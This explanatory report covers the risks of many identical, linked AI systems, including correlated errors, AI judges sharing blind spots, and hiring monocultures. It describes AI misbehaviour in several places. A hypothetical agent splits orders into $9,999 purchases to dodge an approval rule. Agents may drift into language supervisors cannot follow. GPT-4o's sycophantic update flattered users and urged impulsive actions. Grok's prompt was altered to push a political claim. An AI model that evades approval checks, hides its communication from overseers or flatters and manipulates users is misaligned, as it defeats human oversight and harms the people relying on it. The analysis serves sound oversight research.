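# Risks of many identical, linked AI systems, and how people could understand, trust and control a unified AI collective

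## What identical, linked and unified mean, and why copies can fail together

Many AI systems now in use are copies of a few trained models. The copies serve different customers and work on different tasks, and a growing number also pass messages and files to one another. One fault, or one party with the right access, can therefore affect a very large number of systems at once. It is also difficult for the people in charge to follow what a large group of AI systems is doing, decide how far to rely on it, and keep the ability to stop it. Parts of the subject are much older than AI. Reliability engineers have studied for decades how duplicate safety equipment fails together, and survey statisticians have long had a formula for how much information a correlated sample provides.

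### Base models, instances and agents

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists largely of a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on an enormous collection of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

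Once training ends, the weights are a file. A company can run a thousand more copies by loading that file onto more chips, without repeating any of the training. It still pays for the chips and electricity each copy uses, but it pays for training, the most expensive step, only once. Adapting a model can also be cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $10,000 on the later, specialised training of its model V3. People can therefore make many products, agents and further-trained versions from a single trained model, which is called a base model.

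An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own working memory, such as the conversation and documents it is processing. An agent is an instance that uses tools to take actions over many steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra software that turns the model's text into actions, such as running a program or querying a database. The software then feeds the results back to the model for the next step.

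Copies have identical weights but can still answer the same question differently, because the software chooses words partly at random. A small change in phrasing can also alter the answer. Products add further differences. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with web access and other components, and a company can put its own standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation. The copies still share whatever training fixed in the weights, including the mistakes.

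### Sameness, linkage and unity

Discussions of AI groups often run together three properties that can occur separately.

Sameness means that systems rest on one model or on closely similar models. When many decisions depend on such systems, the situation is called a monoculture. These systems can share a fault without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical fraud detection system of five agents, all further-trained versions of one base model. Fraudsters discover a pattern of wording that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

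Sameness is a matter of degree. Competing companies often build models with similar designs and train them on overlapping data by similar methods. Some developers also use distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Two models with different names and owners may therefore have more in common than a buyer would guess.

Linkage means that systems can pass messages, files or learned changes to one another, so a fault in one can spread to others. In another hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The error can spread even if the later agents don't share the visual weakness that caused the misreading, because they treat the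 figure as correct. Errors can also spread through discussion, when agents adopt a confident early claim and repeat it until their agreement looks like evidence.

Unity means that linked instances pursue shared aims with shared knowledge, so people can treat them as one actor, a unified collective. Linkage does not guarantee this. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with one agent that must keep products in stock and another that must limit the money tied up in unsold goods. When the second agent starts requiring approval for any order over $10,000, the first splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. The two agents could be exact copies in constant contact and still work against each other because their instructions conflict. In an intermediate arrangement, a central agent divides a task among helpers that all serve one aim but generally cannot see the whole task.

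A remedy for one of these properties may do nothing about another. Cutting the connections between the five fraud agents would leave them all with the same blind spot, but replacing some of them with a different model might help. At the manufacturer, a different model in purchasing could easily have accepted the same wrong forecast, and checking the figure before it went any further would have helped more.

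Deliberate influence can spread by the same routes as accidental faults. A single point of influence is a place, such as a training run or a system prompt, where someone can change the behaviour of all copies at once. Reid and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, whose system prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok appeared to treat this as an order to be politically incorrect, without anyone having to alter the copies one by one.

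### Common-cause failure

Designers of dangerous machinery protect it with redundancy, installing several parts that do the same job so that the loss of one does no harm. A nuclear plant might have three emergency cooling pumps where one would be enough. If the pumps fail independently, all three will almost never be out of action together. But suppose all three come from one maker and have a seal that fails in very hot water. An accident that heats the water will disable every pump when the plant needs them, so the extra pumps give no protection against that defect.

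This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a defect or an input. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes. Redundancy is supposed to remove any single point of failure, meaning a component whose fault brings down everything that depends on it, but a shared cause puts one back.

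The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long treated identical parts and links between parts as separate dangers in reactors. Its *Item C-13* began as a concern about identical components in identical or nearly identical conditions. The NRC later widened it to include failures that trigger one another in sequence and simultaneous failures that come from a single fault.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025) covers 2,068 common-cause events at nuclear plants that participating countries had reported by February 2022. Every redundant part in the group failed completely in only 160 of them, about 8%. Almost 60% of these complete failures involved human failure, such as inadequate procedures or poor maintenance, and the agency concluded that human action or design was a more common cause than defective manufacturing. In one case, sandblasting outside a building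 polluted the air supply of the emergency diesel generators inside and damaged their engines. In another, workers replaced both instruments that measured a tank's level but did not update the calibration procedure. Neither instrument could then monitor the tank correctly, and the functional test could not detect the fault.

If the comparison with AI holds, buying models from several developers deals with only part of the problem. Systems built on very different models can still fail together if their operators give them the same faulty instructions, connect them to the same corrupted database or follow the same mistaken maintenance procedure.

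### How much protection a correlated group gives

Simple arithmetic shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose a company has three AI checkers inspect each new piece of software, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 30% of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, perhaps a type of fault that was absent from the training data of their common base model. Then 3% of faults (30% of 10%) get past all three checkers for that reason. Coincidental joint misses add only about 0.04 percentage points, so the total is about 3%, thirty times the figure for independent checkers. Using 100 checkers instead of three would hardly lower the total if they all had the same blind spot.

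*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a very similar model to analyse groups of AI agents. In this model, there is a set probability that the agents in a group are all right or all wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. The paper's reason for this assumption is that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors.

A more general measure is the effective number: the number of fully independent decision-makers that would give the same protection as a correlated group. For n decision-makers it is

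n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two of them. An r of 0 means that errors in one are unrelated to errors in another, and an r of 1 means that they always err together.

The formula comes from how much the average of n votes varies by chance. If a single vote has variance v and the votes are independent, their average has variance v/n, so more votes make the average steadier. Correlation adds a contribution from every pair of voters, and the variance becomes (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have this same variance. According to *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which derives the formula for teams of AI agents, the result is exact when all pairs are equally correlated and approximate otherwise.

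For a thousand decision-makers with r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.5, and 1,000 divided by 500.5 is just under 2. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however large the group becomes.

| Correlation r | 3 decision-makers | 10 decision-makers | 1,000 decision-makers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
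| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible assumption. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among the outputs of five models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

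The effective number measures how steady a group's average is, not how often the group is right. A thousand copies of an excellent model will give excellent answers most of the time, although the last 999 add little assurance. The formula can also understate the risk that all members of a group are wrong at once. The three software checkers have an effective number of about 1.9, but their joint miss rate of 3% is what we would expect from only about 1.5 independent checkers.

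### What standardisation buys

Organisations have sound reasons to run many copies of one model. Reid and colleagues call this the status quo, and point out that using different models takes resources and gives up the predictability and easier maintenance that come with standardising on one. Staff who know how one copy behaves have a fair idea of how the others will behave, and they can learn something about all the copies by testing one. Copies also help with faults that affect only one of them at a time. If a server crashes, another can take over its work, and a vote among several copies can cancel out errors caused by random word choice.

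Diversity can reduce accuracy as well as raise costs. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the full panel of nine, because weaker judges with overlapping errors diluted its verdicts. A company that replaces some of its copies with a worse model for variety may end up with more mistakes overall.

The largest benefit is that one correction can reach every copy. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it or rewrite its system prompt and deploy the change everywhere, though copies that other people have downloaded stay as they are until their holders replace them. A decision to stop can also apply everywhere. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reported that the robotaxi company Waymo paused freeway rides in every market after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. Customers elsewhere lost a service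 because of one state's ban, but no city had to wait for its own regulator to act.

A bad update can spread as widely as a good one. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can change how a whole group of agents behaves, and they advise retesting every updated agent. Standardisation therefore tends to replace many small, scattered failures with fewer, larger ones. Whether that is better depends on how quickly someone notices a fault and how much harm it does before then.

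### What people need from an interface

People's ability to notice and correct a fault depends on the interface, which is everything they use to see what a system does, question it, direct it and stop it. This includes chat windows, activity logs, alarms and off switches. An adequate interface must let people understand the group, trust it to the right degree and control it, whether they are investigators reading agents' records after an attack or operators supervising a hundred robots.

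It is hard for people to understand what the group is doing, and why, because no one can read the messages of thousands of agents as they appear. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that communicate only with one another may, over time, adapt their language for efficiency until human supervisors can no longer follow it. People also need to know where a statement came from, because ten agents reporting the same fact may have made ten observations or may all be repeating one.

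If people's trust in the group doesn't match its record, they may waste good work or let errors through. Agreement can lead them to trust it too much, because agreement is strong evidence among independent experts but may be weak evidence among copies. When all nine of the judges tested by Kohli agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A screen that shows only "nine out of nine agree" can therefore make people too confident in the verdict.

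Controlling the group in time may require people to redirect a single instance, isolate a few, or halt them all. If the copies share a fault, stopping one leaves the fault running in the others, but stopping them all also stops whatever depends on them. Human attention also limits control. Researchers measure this limit as fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise without their performance dropping. Control of a unified collective also depends on who has the right to give it orders, which is even harder to settle for a company run entirely by copies of one AI.

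## Three hundred and fifty language models tested for shared errors

A company can buy AI systems from two different developers so that one catches the other's mistakes, but this helps only if the systems make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer, and the more accurate models did so more often.

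In a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues use "monoculture collapse" to mean agents built on the same or similar models failing together. Their fraud detection example involved five versions of one base model. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that five models from five companies could also share a blind spot, though researchers have since disputed how much of the overlap in errors comes from defects in the models and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

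### How alike the errors were

Two of the three datasets came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same questions. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

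Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions just because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. A Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and the average pair matched on 42.3% of them, against 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm matched more often than random choice would produce.

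A few pairs were nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer could have paid for both and treated their answers as independent opinions.

The team then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's matching rate, and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where architecture is often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more. The regression implies that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match on about 74% of their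 joint errors. The best models from two rival companies may therefore make more similar errors than two mediocre models from the same company.

All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. If the trend with accuracy has continued, the newer models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

### Ten employers and one good applicant

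Hiring is the standard example in research on shared errors, because one person often applies to many employers. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants, and one good applicant applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If they all use one model that always gives the same result for the same application, the chance is 30%.

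The employers would not notice the difference, because each still rejects 30% of good applicants. The average good applicant also still gets three wrong rejections out of ten, but under the shared model those rejections all fall on the same people. Even partial overlap has a large effect, as with the three software checkers. If a shared cause accounts for a third of each employer's mistakes, about 10% of good applicants will be rejected everywhere.

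Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) named this effect outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In the example, the shared model gives a result of about 51,000. Dividing by the expected share allows comparison between accurate and inaccurate systems, since inaccurate systems will more often all fail the same person even when their errors are unrelated.

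The researchers hypothesized that systems with shared components would fail the same people. On three fairness datasets, training the systems on the same data reliably had this effect. Building them on the same base model gave mixed results, which surprised the team. Overlap was consistently higher when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small final layer on top than when they adjusted the model's own weights for each task. A shared base model is therefore a reason to check for shared failures, but it does not by itself show how large the overlap will be.

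Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with language models and real résumés. In their simulation, each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If one model ranked the applicants for every employer, 75% would get no interview, since all the employers would interview the same quarter. When the employers used a varied mix of models, around 20% of applicants got no interview, far fewer than with a single model but far more than with independent choices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

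A broader comparison, *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025), had more reassuring results. It tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, and concluded that models are similar but that people rarely face exclusion with no recourse. Even a single model's predictions changed somewhat when the wording of the prompt changed. The difference between the rarity of such exclusion here and the 20% in the hiring simulation may be partly due to how selective the simulated employers were, because the more applicants each employer turns away, the more will be rejected by all of them.

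### Four million real applications

Simulations do not show whether this happens to actual job seekers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. A model then recommended some applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest any further.

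Among applicants to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of applicants to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, these figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The paper's baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed figures.

They then applied the same method to an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of universal rejections in that experiment was very close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers, not recommendations from a model. But it suggests that the excess at pymetrics came from the common vendor and is not a general feature of hiring.

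The excess had more than one cause. Some companies used the same model, with 42 models serving more than one employer. More often, the models differed but used the same input, because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. One poor performance in the games could therefore hurt someone's applications for most of a year, even if every employer used a different model.

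Few of these people were hopeless candidates. The team had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants on 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers simulated applicants who applied more widely within a plausible range of positions, the applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

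Pooled figures also hid a difference by race. The US guideline calls for scrutiny if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions combined, the models recommended Black applicants at a rate that met this guideline. But in about 11% of individual positions, the rate for Black applicants was below the threshold by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

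These were game-based tests, not language models, so the percentages may not apply to newer tools. The same researchers note in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* that developers are now building hiring tools on language models and agents. A Resume Genius survey, cited in elmerdata's blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that 58% of 1,500 US hiring managers were using AI to screen applications in June 2026, up from 35% a year earlier.

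### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

Universal rejection harms applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can also leave employers worse off, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

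For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's own staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The figures below use the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

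| Rankings used | Average value to Firm 1 | Average value to Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own staff | 62.1 | 62.1 | 124.1 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its own staff | 63.8 | 61.4 | 125.3 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 61.8 | 61.8 | 123.6 |

Firm 1 does better with the algorithm whatever Firm 2 does. It gets 63.8 instead of 62.1 if Firm 2 relies on its staff, and 61.8 instead of 61.4 if Firm 2 uses the algorithm. The same is true for Firm 2, so both adopt it, and each gets 61.8, which is less than the 62.1 each got before the algorithm existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, in which a new road can slow every driver down because all of them have good reason to use it.

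The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the same ranking, that firm has to take the second candidate on the list, and any mistake that ranked a weak candidate too high affects it too. With its own ranking, it gets a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox appears under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is worth more on average than the second choice on that list. Second, a firm hiring second does better if its rival chose with a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the firms' staff that each firm will choose to use, even though it leaves the two of them worse off.

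The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and a somewhat better algorithm removes it. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 64% of the time, the total with both firms using it would rise to 126.9, more than they achieved with their own staff. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. According to elmerdata, the limit is a factor of two, so selfish choices by the firms can at worst halve the total value of the hires.

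Kim and colleagues tested the theory by having language models rank applicants for 15 firms, then judged the outcome using the researchers' own ratings of the applicants. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as predicted. They did best when they used the latest models from five companies. These models made more similar errors than a random selection would have, but the gain from their accuracy outweighed the loss from their similarity.

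### What sameness does for applicants

The simulations also showed a benefit for applicants, which depends on the number of jobs being fixed. If every firm likes the same people, those people receive many offers but take only one job each, and the other firms move down the list. Applicants who found a job got one they ranked higher when all firms used a single model than under any other arrangement. Using a single model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to apply everywhere. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

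In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use the same point to defend algorithmic monoculture in general. Raghavan had co-written the 2021 paper on the paradox. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. An applicant rejected by one firm may well be next on another firm's list, because the people ranked higher have already taken jobs. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to find, since investigators would have only one ranking to examine.

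Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a monoculture loses information. Different algorithms can correct one another's mistakes, and they are more likely to try unfamiliar types of candidate. But firms could in principle combine all the algorithms into one and share it, which would do at least as well as using them separately. Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear whether this would be feasible in practice.

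Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers is strongest where someone will fill every place. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues counted people who never reached a human recruiter, and that number can rise even when the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan reply that reaching a recruiter is worth little to someone who does not get the job. The argument does not apply to safety checks, because checkers are not bound to find a fixed number of faults. If all the models that inspect a piece of software miss the same fault, it stays in the software.

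### Models that check other models

Developers increasingly use language models as "AI judges" to grade other models' work, because having people read it all is too slow and expensive. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading will accept many of them as correct.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right. A judge that is also right 80% of the time marks the answers against its own. If their errors are unrelated, the judge will be wrong on 40 of the 200 questions the model missed. It will have chosen the same wrong option on about a third of those, so it will pass about 13 wrong answers. If instead the judge is wrong on 120 of the 200, and the two choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, as the average pair did on Helm, the judge will pass 72.

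| | Unrelated errors | Similar errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked right | 13 | 72 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 160 | 80 |
| Score the judge awards (true score 80%) | 65.3% | 79.2% |

The similar judge accepts more than five times as many wrong answers, but it also marks 80 correct answers wrong. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so the score it awards is very close to the true one, which could easily lead its users to trust it.

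Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this similarity called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate they are:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models in the example made errors independently, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the questions. Both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 1.3 percentage points. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. With similar errors, the two models agree on 79.2% of questions, so CAPA is (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.40. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, 1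 means complete agreement, and a negative value means they agree less than chance would predict.

An older measure, error consistency, recorded only whether each model was right or wrong, so two models that gave different wrong answers counted as agreeing. CAPA counts them as disagreeing. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, where available. If one model gives an option a 51% chance and another gives it 49%, CAPA treats them as nearly agreeing, even though they will pick different answers.

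Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to questions from a difficult general-knowledge exam. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. This was partly because better models also tend to resemble good judges, but all nine still favoured similar models after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a large model from Meta 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, which was marked with an answer key, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

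Stopping a model from marking its own work isn't enough. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a judge model's answers as the key. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers before relying on the scores.

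Adding more judges or asking the same model again may not help much. The panel of nine that Kohli tested was worth about two independent judges. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a single model repeats every time someone asks it the same question. Consistency can look like reliability, and they found that error-detection methods often miss these errors.

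Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more where the two had initially made different mistakes, since it could learn something new. Differences between models therefore help with both catching errors and teaching, but they seem to be shrinking. Among 130 models sorted by accuracy, the more accurate ones had a higher CAPA with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

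### Shared defects or hard questions

Two students who fail the same exam question may have learned from the same faulty textbook, or the question may have been very hard. When models share errors, neither CAPA nor the matching rate of Kim and colleagues separates these two explanations. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate them using records of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between pairs of models was high, at 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. The two figures are on different scales, so subtracting them would not show how much of the agreement came from difficulty. They suggest, however, that most of the overlap came from questions that were hard for nearly every model.

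The adjustment uses a technique from educational testing, item response theory. It estimates the chance that a given model will answer a given question correctly as

σ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The analyst then compares each actual answer with this estimate. If two models both fail a question that each had only a 5% chance of answering, their failure is no surprise and adds almost nothing to the remaining correlation. If both fail a question that each had a 95% chance of answering, it adds a great deal.

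Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied a similar adjustment to the two leaderboards that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. They estimated a separate difficulty for every answer option to account for unusually tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

The method's weakness is that it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose all the models learned an outdated medical dosage from the same web pages. Nearly all of them would get a question about it wrong, and the calculation would classify the question as very hard, although any pharmacist could answer it. The shared defect would then disappear from the results, because the adjustment would attribute it to the question's difficulty.

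Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 random forests, a simple type of prediction program, which they trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The programs were bound to be similar, but when the researchers analysed them by themselves, they found no excess agreement. The correlation appeared only after they added programs of other types, which got some of the supposedly hard cases right. Similarly, OpenAI's models looked unrelated until the researchers added models from other companies. An analysis can therefore miss a defect that a group of models shares if it includes no models without that defect. Jo and colleagues also proved that an analyst who keeps adding hidden factors, such as difficulty, can explain away any pattern of agreement.

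The researchers could not determine whether the HELM models share a real defect or whether the same questions were just hard for all of them. They did find some monoculture among the Hugging Face models, which were more varied. The models fell into two clusters that corresponded to who had built them and how, not to the subjects they were good at.

Goel and colleagues had found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so they did not think difficulty explained the trend they had seen. This appears to conflict with the results of Zinner and of Jo and colleagues, but the methods differ. Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity rises as questions get harder, while the later studies estimated how hard each question was for the models and removed everything that difficulty could explain.

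For someone who relies on several models to check one another, a joint failure does the same harm whichever explanation is right. Unadjusted agreement better shows how much protection the group gives on the kind of work it was tested on. The adjusted figure is more useful for deciding what to do when that protection is lacking. If the shared errors are confined to one family of models, adding a model from outside that family should help. If the questions are hard for every available model, buying another will achieve little, and the money would be better spent on a human expert or a direct test, such as running a program to see whether it works.

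Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to ten models and found a small positive correlation (0.068) between the errors of different model families after adjusting for difficulty. The groups of models that tended to fail together had almost nothing to do with which companies made them, so counting vendors is a poor way to count independent checks. A shared input could have a much larger effect than shared training. In a severe test that gave the models conflicting instructions, joint failures became 4.3 times as frequent. Milder shared faults, such as the same piece of wrong evidence, had a modest effect on older models and no clear effect on current ones.

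## One ChatGPT update that changed the answers of every copy

A developer can give every copy of a model a new fault in two days by updating it, while training on similar data can give many models the same blind spot over several years. OpenAI did the former by accident in April 2025, when a change to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made its answers excessively agreeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls this sycophancy, meaning answers that look better to the reader without being any better.

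OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that, besides flattering users, the answers validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

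### From release to rollback in five days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

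OpenAI could correct every copy through the same central control that had spread the fault. Users did not have to install anything, and OpenAI did not have to work out which copies were affected. A new system prompt works fast because it is only text, but it leaves the fault in the weights. A rollback removes the fault, provided the developer has kept a good earlier version. Neither fix could undo any decision someone had made over the weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement.

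### Why the tests missed it

Late in training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program scores them on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

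A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although none of the scores had changed.

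Before release, the update's results on standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch it measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

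The trial with users was a weak check for sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the new training signal also rewarded. An answer that won approval for bad reasons could therefore do well in both training and the trial. The AI judges in the previous section failed in a similar way when they shared errors with the models they graded. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems can now block a launch, even when the metrics are good.

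### An insider's edit and an owner's instruction

Three weeks later, somebody changed another chatbot, Elon Musk's Grok, on purpose. On 14 May 2025, Grok, which is made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. In an example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user had asked about a baseball player's salary.

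VentureBeat quoted xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made the change. According to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The answers stopped within a few hours. These details come from xAI, and VentureBeat found the statement far from precise about who was responsible and what had happened technically.

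It was the second such case in a few months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reported that in February, Grok had briefly censored sources that mentioned Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for that change too.

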